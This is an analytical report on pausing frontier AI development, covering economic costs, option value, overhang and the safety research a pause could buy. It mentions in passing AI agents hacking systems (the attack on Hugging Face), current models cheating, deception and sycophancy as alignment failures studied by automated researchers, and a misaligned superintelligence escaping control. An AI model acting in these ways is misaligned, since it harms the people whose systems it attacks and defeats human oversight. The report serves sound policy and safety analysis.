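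### What a halt would cost in money and cures

Estimates of the benefits differ widely. According to Häggström's summary, Amodei hopes for a century of scientific progress in a decade. Economists tend to expect far less. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a forecast by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

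The economists' main reason is what they call weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these human steps. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) forecasts modest growth effects over that period, even though it accepts that AI itself will improve very fast. These forecasts may be too low, since AI agents are now taking over research work that people did a year or two ago.

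Under the low forecast, a halt would cost little. Suppose Americans lost the whole 4%, with the loss growing evenly from 2026 to 2040. The total loss would be about 28% of one year's output. Under the values in Jones's work on safety spending, the halt would be worth that loss if it lowered the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. If AI would instead raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, each year of delay would leave output in every later year about 7% lower than it would have been without the delay.

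Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may also bring the harm forward, because breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the economy. This is a reason to think a halt would forgo fewer benefits in its early years than later on.

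Medicine also has bottlenecks. The blog dw2blog argues that research on ageing lacks experimental data on combinations of treatments, and that a more capable AI would not supply them. AlphaFold itself relied on protein structures that researchers had spent five decades collecting. Bostrom makes a similar point about AI just short of AGI, since new treatments have to go through trials and then reach most of the world. His models nevertheless assume that the death rate falls on the day of a successful launch. Leaving out the lag between launch and treatment matters little, because the lag would follow a launch in any year. Adding a ten-year lag to the basic model hardly changes the best delay.

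The best delay depends more on what people could have without superintelligence. If existing models, narrow tools and ordinary research raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the best delay would grow from 9.4 years to about 17, assuming a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year. Bostrom agrees with the principle, writing that it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

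A critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper complained that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. In the same discussion, Bostrom noted that longevity research has been slow so far. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and counts that as another reason for any pause to come late. People who want an early halt would reply that today's AI has barely begun to change medicine, so nobody knows how much it could do there without further advances.

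### Counting only people alive now

All of Bostrom's models assume the person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only for the people it kills. Häggström finds this strange in someone whose earlier papers put so much weight on the far future. He also thinks that policymakers may read the paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can answer any objection by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Several forum commenters made similar complaints, and some called the view sociopathic.

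Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is right all things considered. He regards it as one part of a complicated ethics and thinks it useful to study the parts separately, as he had done with the impersonal view in earlier papers. He had meant to include an impersonal analysis in this paper too, but it was already long, and he says that analysis "might never get done". He also defended the person-affecting view as closer to how governments behave, because they spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. A critic answered that governments plan for decades of climate change and centuries of nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

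An analysis that leaves out future people can still favor caution. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation. But they find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, as Jones found for AI. Bostrom arrives at early launch dates because he also counts the prospect of enormously longer lives.

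One forum commenter tested the view with two deals. In the first, superintelligence has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life. In the second, it is certain to kill a random 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Bostrom's first calculation rates the deals as equal. Nearly everyone would find the second monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) draws the same distinction in economic terms. Having children offsets some of the loss from a person's own death, but not if humanity goes extinct.

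Bostrom answered that his calculation shows which risks raise life expectancy, but not that they are acceptable. His later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. The commenter replied that the same test also applies to the later models. For example, if the starting risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

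The early dates move much later once people give even modest weight to later generations, so Bostrom's point that the two deals differ morally, though correct, does little to support them. The same commenter suggested supposing that people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, they could then wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

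Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population, though not everyone, to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that they would, because he thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's wishes for their families, but thinks they roughly cancel out, because the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. Bostrom also notes that people can misunderstand their own interests. Häggström calls it paternalism to overrule them on those grounds when a mistake would kill everyone.

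Other commenters doubted that the benefits would reach everyone. If one person in ten got the 1,400 years and the rest lived as they do now, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but nine people in ten would be taking that risk without benefiting. Some feared that whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence could dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's models omit that danger because they include no outcome worse than death.

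## Which mistake can be undone: irreversibility and option value

Supporters of a pause often argue that governments could end a mistaken one, whereas nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped control. Opponents reply that a ban might be just as permanent in practice. Economists weigh such choices with a method they developed in the 1970s for decisions about wild land.

### What waiting is worth

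Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate 1974 paper, studied decisions between an irreversible option and a reversible one when more information is expected. They found that keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits this value because it replaces each uncertain outcome with its average and then selects the option with the best average.

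The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains valuable genetic information. Suppose it leaves the forest alone for now. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total and farming it later is worth 140. If it doesn't, farming it later is still worth 140, but keeping it is worth only 60. At even odds, committing today to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Keeping it for now and deciding later is worth 230, because the government gets 320 if the forest proves valuable and 140 if it doesn't. Clearing the forest today is therefore justified only if it is worth more than 230, whereas a calculation that ignored the option to decide later would set the threshold at 190.

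The extra 40 is the option value. If *D* and *P* are what developing and preserving will turn out to be worth, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

option value = E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

Option value is never negative, since choosing after learning the facts is at least as good as choosing before. But a positive option value does not mean that waiting is best. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote the 1974 paper's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, but the benefits may still exceed the costs.

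Option value comes entirely from learning. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that someone who will know no more next year than this year gains nothing by postponing a decision. New information is also useless to someone who cannot act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about when companies should adopt AI, cites earlier work that uses the term "option" only where there is a credible right to act later and a limit to the possible loss. By that standard, a pause that governments could never lift contains no option.

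### When only building teaches anything

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time. In 1984, several economists pointed out that it sometimes comes only from development, which strengthens the case for some development now. An oil company, for example, has to drill to learn whether a seabed holds oil.

Fisher and Hanemann accept this, but they ask whether development is the only way to learn, and how much of it is needed. A few exploratory wells may be enough. They also think scientists usually learn about environmental harm through separate research, as when biologists study a plant's medicinal uses without felling the forest around it. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, add that bigger tests tend to teach more, because felling a few trees shows little about whether a species will die out. Even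 so, the chance to learn from a test can lead to more preservation, because someone who would otherwise have cleared the whole forest may clear part of it and look at the result.

Economists who study AI disagree along the same lines. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the dangers as time passes, however much AI it uses. In their model, some industries may be unable to give up AI once they depend on it, so the best plan is to adopt it gradually and speed up only when a disaster seems unlikely. The model also implies that technology that improves faster should generally be adopted more slowly, because it could do more damage as it becomes more capable.

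Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that some harms may appear only in use. Suppose there are two periods, that using AI is worth 1 in each, and that harm, if there is any, costs 2 in each. If use taught nothing, people should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below a half. In Gans's model, a period of full use reveals the truth. If people can then stop, adoption makes sense up to a chance of two-thirds, since a bad first period at least prevents a bad second one. If they can't stop, full adoption makes sense only below one-third, and at even odds they should start by adopting it halfway. (These figures ignore discounting.)

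Gans is thinking of harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. His argument doesn't apply to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. If we knew the point past which people could no longer recover from a failure, his argument could still support building stronger models up to that point.

A closed test is one way to learn from a system without releasing it, but it works only if the system stays inside the test environment. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, want regulators to choose between immediate release and a trial in a "sandbox", and then to allow or refuse public release based on the trial's results.

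Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning, from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. Some side effects become visible only after both. They recommend a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as news comes in, since going slowly preserves the option of stopping later. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately knows, and that it is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later. That should appeal to people who fear that a pause would outlive its purpose, although the proof assumes a regulator who always wants what is best for the public.

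They also think that, with hindsight, the 2023 open letter was premature. More powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026, when they wrote, and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is good evidence that a six-month pause in 2023 would have prevented little. It is weaker evidence that the signatories were wrong to ask for one, since continuing could have been a bad gamble even though it turned out well.

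### Three things that may be irreversible

The OECD notes that climate policy can go wrong irreversibly in two ways, because money spent on preventing warming can't be recovered and warming can't be reversed. A decision about pausing AI could go wrong irreversibly in at least three ways.

Releasing a superintelligence is the clearest case of an irreversible step. If it is misaligned and more capable than the people trying to stop it, they will not get a second attempt. The developer of an ordinary frontier model can undo its training by deleting the weights, as long as nobody else has a copy.

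A ban may also be hard to reverse. Companies, workers and governments could come to depend on it, and even safety researchers might never agree that it was time to lift it. But people would still be alive to reconsider a mistaken ban. If governments had a 2% chance of lifting the ban each year, it would last 50 years on average and have an 87% chance of ending within a century.

The chance to pause may disappear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a short pause by one country could take advantage of the concentration of frontier development in the United States, whereas a longer one would need global enforcement. As chips and model weights spread and training becomes cheaper, more countries and companies have to agree before a pause achieves anything. A government that waits for better evidence may get it only after losing the means to act on it. The early halt that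 Scher and colleagues want is partly a precaution against waiting too long.

Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, works out when a pause should start in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Another month of pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, is greater than the danger from existing models during that month. Gan applies this to estimates from the AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In Gan's calculation, a 12-month pause at the beginning reduces the risk to 15% if the freed computing power goes to safety research.

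In Gan's model, pausing later usually works less well, because by then the current models are more dangerous and less of the danger is still to come. At ordinary levels of safety research, pausing after about month 16 does more harm than good. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and lessons from weaker models also go out of date. When Gan assumed that productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start was month nine, but that still left a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Starting too early therefore does little harm in this case, whereas a pause that starts too late can be wasted. Bostrom, who favours a late pause, seems to expect a much larger burst of safety progress than a tripling, so the two results may not conflict.

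The analysis so far has treated the world as a single decision-maker. In standard option theory, a company that is uncertain enough will postpone an irreversible investment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why competitors racing towards AGI may not. If a catastrophe would hurt all of them equally, whoever caused it, letting a rival go first offers no protection. The harm from a catastrophe, however large, therefore doesn't affect each competitor's decision about timing. Waiting may benefit everyone collectively without being in any one country's interest.

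### Building, banning and pausing in numbers

A small example, with numbers made up for this report, shows how much depends on a pause ending. Suppose a safe superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe 0, and a world that never builds superintelligence 30. During a pause, people find out whether superintelligence would be safe. If it would be, they build it and get 95 instead of 100 because of the delay. If it wouldn't be, they never build it and get 30.

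At a 20% risk of catastrophe, building now is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and a permanent ban is worth 30. A pause is worth

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 30 = 82

which is slightly better than building now. But a pause that never ends is simply a ban, worth 30. If *s* is the chance of this, the pause is worth 82 × (1 − *s*) + 30 × *s*, and it falls below 80 once *s* exceeds about 4%.

| Risk of catastrophe | Build now | Permanent ban | Pause | The pause loses its edge if its chance of never ending exceeds |
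|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 30 | 91.75 | It has no edge |
| 20% | 80 | 30 | 82 | About 4% |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 62.5 | About 38% |
| 80% | 20 | 30 | 43 | No limit, as even a ban beats building |

Compared with building now, the pause gains 30 if superintelligence is dangerous and loses 5 if it is safe, so it is the better choice when the risk is above one in seven. Just above that level, the advantage is so small that a slight chance of the pause never being lifted wipes it out. Two people who agree on how likely governments are to lift a pause can still disagree about whether to have one if one puts the risk at 20% and the other at 50%.

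At a 20% risk, the option value in this example is 6, because the pause is worth 82 and would be worth 76 if it taught nothing. Its advantage over building now is only 2. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if you wait (6 here) from the net value of waiting (2 here), both of which are called "option value". Quoting the first as if it were the second triples the apparent advantage of a pause.

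False alarms do the same damage as a pause that gets stuck. In either case, people give up a superintelligence that would have been safe, but lose nothing if it would have been dangerous, since they would not have built it anyway. At a 20% risk, the pause would again lose its advantage if people judged a safe system dangerous more than about 4% of the time. At a 50% risk, the limit is again 38%. Governments therefore need both the willingness to lift the pause and a test that a safe system can pass.

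People may also learn less from waiting than they do in the example. Suppose they sometimes fail to notice a real danger during the pause and then build the system.

| How often the pause reveals a real danger | Value at 20% risk | Value at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 82 | 62.5 |
| Half the time | 79 | 55 |
| Never | 76 | 47.5 |
| (Building now, for comparison) | 80 | 50 |

To be worthwhile, a pause has to reveal at least two-thirds of real dangers if the risk is 20%, but only one in six if the risk is 50%. A pause that reveals fewer dangers must also be less likely to become permanent. At a 50% risk, the break-even chance of never lifting the pause falls from 38% to 20% if it reveals half the dangers.

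In the same example, a government that planned to pause later but no longer could would have to go ahead, and would lose 2 points at a 20% risk or 12.5 at a 50% risk. Here too, the higher the risk, the stronger the reason to act early.

The example leaves out at least one benefit of a pause, which is that safety researchers might make the system less dangerous in the meantime. It also subtracts 5 for the delay only when people go on to build. Subtracting the 5 whether or not they build would make the pause worth 81 at a 20% risk and 60 at a 50% risk.

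### If future people count

Counting the delay as a loss of 5 might suit someone who expects to live through a short pause. On the impersonal view, the loss is close to zero, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He accepted that every year of delay wastes an enormous amount, because stars burn energy that could have supported huge numbers of people. But galaxies last for billions of years. If the future is a billion years long, we would lose 1% of it to a 10-million-year delay and all of it to extinction. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 models lead to much shorter delays because they count only people alive now.

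Matthew Barnett, who warned in 2023 that a pause might become indefinite, doubts the assumptions behind the older argument: that a universe with twice as many people is twice as good, that the people alive today are replaceable, and that a civilisation which starts spreading through space 10 million years late will be as valuable as one that starts now. Barnett finds the last assumption odd in people who worry about AI. If human values can survive millions of years of cultural and biological change, they can't be very fragile, and it is less clear why giving them to an AI should be so hard. A supporter of delay could answer that a 30-year pause would change human values very little, and that the case for it doesn't depend on the 10-million-year figure.

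A permanent ban is much harder to justify on the impersonal view than a long delay. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Humanity survives but never develops the technology it would need to achieve most of its potential. Someone who accepts both of Bostrom's papers should be willing to wait a very long time for superintelligence, but regard giving it up forever as almost as bad as extinction.

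Suppose instead that the delay loses no value and that a world that never builds superintelligence is worth 1 rather than 30. Suppose also that people who discover a danger during the pause have an even chance of eventually fixing it, which makes their position worth about 50. At a 20% risk, a pause that ends is then worth 90, and building at once is better only if the pause has more than an 11% chance of never ending. If nobody could ever fix the danger, that threshold would be about 0.25%. With these numbers, a permanent ban is worse than building with a 98% chance of extinction, which many people would take as a reason to distrust the numbers, or the view.

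### Other dangers while waiting

A long wait is safe only if nothing else destroys humanity first. Binder's 2021 model of when to deploy AGI includes this risk. It maximizes humanity's chance of a good future and leaves out any benefit from getting there sooner. Under the model, people should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance that the system is safe exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

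If safety research reduces the AI risk at a steady rate *k*, and the background risk of extinction is *b* a year, people should launch when the remaining AI risk has fallen to

*b* / (*b* + *k*)

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and AI risk falling by 10% a year, this comes to about 1%. Starting from a 50% risk, people would wait almost 40 years. Bostrom's 2026 formula gives about nine years for the same starting risk and rate of progress. The results differ mainly because Bostrom uses an individual's chance of dying, about 2.5% a year, while Binder uses a 0.1% annual chance for humanity as a whole.

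Governments may use their own figure. One that saw a 1% chance each year of destruction in a war would launch AI once the AI risk had fallen to about 9%, long before humanity as a whole should want it to. Binder concludes that publishing safety research could therefore increase the danger in some cases. If researchers published a technique that reduced the risk from 15% to 5%, this government would launch instead of waiting, although the best policy for everyone would be to wait for 1%.

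In Binder's model, a permanent ban is never the best choice unless the background risk can fall towards zero. With a constant risk, however small, humanity eventually dies out anyway, so even a very dangerous superintelligence is worth trying at some point. If safety research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch it at once.

The philosopher Toby Ord wants humanity first to lower the risk of extinction and keep it low, and then to spend a long time working out what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. He calls this the long reflection. Another philosopher, William MacAskill, has suggested that it might last a million years. People would be learning mostly about values during this time, so a proof that superintelligence was safe would not be enough to end it. But the long reflection can't begin until the world is secure, and some people think that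 only advanced AI could make it that secure.

### Whether the argument proves too much

During the 2023 debate, a reader argued from option value that more time to think before building the most powerful systems would make people less likely to get stuck with a mediocre future. The reader thought a 2% better chance of utopia mattered far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Matthew Barnett objected that this looked like a general rule of postponing large changes to the world. He asked whether it would have been good to delay the industrial revolution, and thought that people who had followed the rule in the past would have held up many kinds of social, material and moral progress.

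One reply was that people in the eighteenth century could not have made much use of the extra time, but that if they could have, perhaps they should have waited. We can now see that the industrial revolution went well overall, but that doesn't show that caution would have been the wrong attitude beforehand.

The first part of this reply is the better one, because it needs no hindsight. Arrow and Fisher's theory favours waiting only if people learn something from it, and there was little to learn about factories and steam engines without building them. The damage from burning coal became apparent only after large-scale use over a long time, so an early delay would have revealed almost nothing about it. Delay would also have prolonged severe poverty. People could correct many mistakes as they went along, for example by banning child labour, and countries that had not yet industrialised could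 watch what happened to those that had.

Barnett's objection therefore applies to a rule of delaying every large change, but not to delaying a change whose worst outcome nobody could correct. Supporters of a pause still need to explain what people would learn about superintelligence during a pause that they could not learn just as well without one.

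## How much safety the extra time would buy

Safety researchers can already do most of what they would do in a pause, such as studying existing models, looking for failures and trying to fix them, while frontier training continues. A pause would let them finish more of this work before a more capable model arrives, and companies could move staff and chips from making models stronger to making them safer. How much this would improve safety depends on when the pause starts and which parts of the research are slow.

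### Stopping early or late

Amodei thinks the question for supporters of a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that they had no good answer in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares working on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects an extra year or two to help a lot now.

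Belrose had made a similar point in the 2023 debate. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought that alignment research done before there were any interesting AIs, such as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the field's later direction. The post concludes that Bostrom's theory was useful but most of his practical guesses now look outdated.

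This is a good argument about 2023, but it doesn't settle when to stop now. Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so someone could always use the argument to wait for one more generation. Waiting helps less once models show the failures that researchers want to study, and current models already cheat and break into other people's systems.

People who want an early halt worry that governments or companies will miss the danger point, and the events of 2026 give them some support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically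 accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, concluded from the public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Forecasters were also surprised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) adds that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. A plan to stop just before AI becomes dangerous relies on measuring them well.

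Bostrom's models favour a late pause and Gan's mostly favour an early one, partly because they make different assumptions about how fast safety research will progress once AI systems are strong. There is now some evidence about how fast it will progress.

### Failures that people can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and used it to retrain a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then tested the retrained model, and the agent repeated the process for up to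 48 hours.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it made no improvement. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

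The agents reduced all ten failures but did not eliminate them. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' access to each other's results or to the survey of earlier research, these figures fell to 17% and 21%.

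For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each took up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people had one attempt and never saw a score. But starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

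An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of the training chips. Anthropic's six-week delay would leave time for 21 such searches in a row. A month is plenty for failures of this kind, and a company could do the work without stopping anything. Such failures are a reason to delay a model's release by a few days or weeks, but they can't justify a halt of several years.

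The method may also work on much stronger models. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training.

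Other failures may appear only when an agent has been working for days. If each trial took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days to test 150 methods, and a month's delay would be enough for a third of one search. More agents would help, but only up to a point, because they learn from each other's earlier results. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

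### Choosing what to work on

Some of the failures that people fear most have no test. Somebody has to decide which research ideas deserve months of work, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether AI models can do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. AI models then had to pick the better proposal in each pair.

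The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could agree with the researchers as often as another researcher would.

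These were also the easier cases. Before the researchers talked to each other, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and some had misread the proposal. People would therefore spend part of any pause on poor ideas, with or without help from AI.

As long as people have to make these choices, a month's delay adds about a month of human thought, however many agents are available to run the experiments. This supports the case for a halt of many years. It also counts against Plan A, which relies on AIs to do most of the alignment research, although those AIs would be more capable than Fable 5.

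AI systems might also produce flawed safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next system in the false belief that it was safe. This could happen even if the AIs were not trying to sabotage anything, because much of the work is hard to check. Extra time helps only if people spend some of it on checking. If they spend it all on producing more research, they may end the pause more confident that their systems are safe without having made them any safer.

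### A month at double speed

Capability research is speeding up in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes from a small team that spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

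METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's model improvement has sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability.

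When AI progress runs at double speed, a one-month pause holds back as much progress as a two-month pause did before. At 1.4 times the old speed it holds back about six weeks' worth, and at 2.9 times almost three months' worth. If safety research still moves at its old speed, a month of pause is therefore worth more than it was in 2024. Mistakes in timing also do more harm, since at double speed a government that noticed the danger point three months late would have allowed as much progress as six months used to bring.

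But safety research may be speeding up too. Cotra estimates how much help AI must be giving Anthropic's researchers. Capabilities depend on computing power and algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also make the easiest discoveries first, so keeping up the new speed takes even more labour. She estimates roughly ten times the labour, with a lot of uncertainty, and says that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

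Suppose AI made safety research ten times faster as well, except for a share *h* that only people can do. The whole would then go faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / 10)

If people have to do a tenth of the work, safety research speeds up by a factor of 5.3. The factor falls to 3.1 if they have to do a quarter and 1.8 if they have to do half. Safety research would keep pace with a doubling in capability progress only if *h*, the share people have to do, were below 44%. Even that threshold is generous, because the formula ignores the chips that safety experiments need. If *h* is small, safety research may keep up without a pause. If *h* is large, safety research will fall behind, which strengthens the case for a pause, but each month of a pause will also achieve less, so the pause would probably need to be long.

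### What builds up while training stops

The overhang argument was a major reason people opposed a short pause in 2023. Chips and algorithms keep improving while frontier training is stopped, and companies use all of that progress at once when it restarts. The sudden jump is a problem because it skips the intermediate models, in which people might have found failures that were still easy to fix.

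The size of the jump depends on what keeps growing. The compute behind top models has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year. If the compute needed for a given performance also halves every 8.4 months, the jump after a complete halt to frontier training would be:

| Length of halt | From more compute | From better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 1.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 4.5 times | 2.7 times | 12 times |
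| 2 years | 20 times | 7.2 times | 150 times |
| 5 years | 1,800 times | 140 times | 260,000 times |

The last row is hardly believable. Companies would not keep buying chips at this rate for five years if they couldn't train anything with them, though they might if they could sell access to existing models. The figures in the algorithm column could be too low, however, because the halving time comes from models released before 2024. If AI now makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, as Cotra estimates, one year's gain from algorithms would be 12-fold instead of 2.7-fold, and the combined jump would be more than 50-fold. A halt that also restricted research would make the jump smaller.

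A compute cap produces a smaller jump than a complete halt. Developers can still train up to the limit, so they use better algorithms as they find them, and only the unused chips accumulate. After two years the jump would be 20-fold. The drawback is that models keep improving during the pause.

The jump would take AI no further than it would have been without a pause, but it would erase most of the time gained. If companies catch up immediately after a two-year halt, a model that would have appeared in the first month arrives almost two years late, but a model due at the end of the second year isn't late at all. Governments could prevent this by raising the limit gradually. The table shows how late models would arrive after a two-year halt, assuming chips and algorithms had kept improving at the usual rate.

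| When the model would have appeared without a halt | No limit afterwards | Limit lets AI improve at twice the old pace | Limit lets AI improve at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 12 months late | 18 months late | 24 months late |
| After 2 years | Not late | 12 months late | 24 months late |
| After 3 years | Not late | 6 months late | 24 months late |
| After 4 years | Not late | Not late | 24 months late |

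Raising the limit at the old pace would keep the full two-year delay and avoid any jump, but some chips would stay idle permanently, and their owners would keep asking to use them. Raising it at twice the old pace would clear the backlog two years after the halt ends, and regulators could test the models at each step.

On these figures, six months of ordinary progress is a 3.5-fold step, while two years of better algorithms alone would be a 7.2-fold step. To allow only an ordinary step, governments would have to set the first limit at about half the compute of the largest training run before the halt. That might be hard to explain to companies that had just waited two years. Belrose predicted in 2023 that competition from countries outside a pause would create pressure to lift it quickly, which would also make a gradual release difficult.

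The overhang argument is therefore strong against a pause that ends on a fixed date with no limits afterwards, which is roughly what the signatories of the 2023 letter seemed to ask for. It is much weaker against a halt that governments lift gradually, if they can keep to that plan.

### Systems already in use

A pause would prevent new dangers from training stronger models, but people would keep using existing ones. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that had already been trained, so halting frontier training the day before would not have stopped them. During a pause, users would keep giving agents more access to their computers, and criminals would keep learning what the models can do.

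Existing capabilities would also get cheaper during a pause, because companies could still make their models more efficient. Some of the savings could come from training new, smaller models, which most pause proposals would allow. If the cost of a given task fell tenfold each year, the same budget would pay for 100 times as much work at today's level after two years. Someone who can afford a few dozen agents now might then be able to run several thousand. People defending computer systems would have the same advantage.

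Nobody knows how dangerous this would be. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe is reassuring, but it covers only one company's models and only the risks from automated research. A monthly risk of 0.1% would add up to 2.4% over two years.

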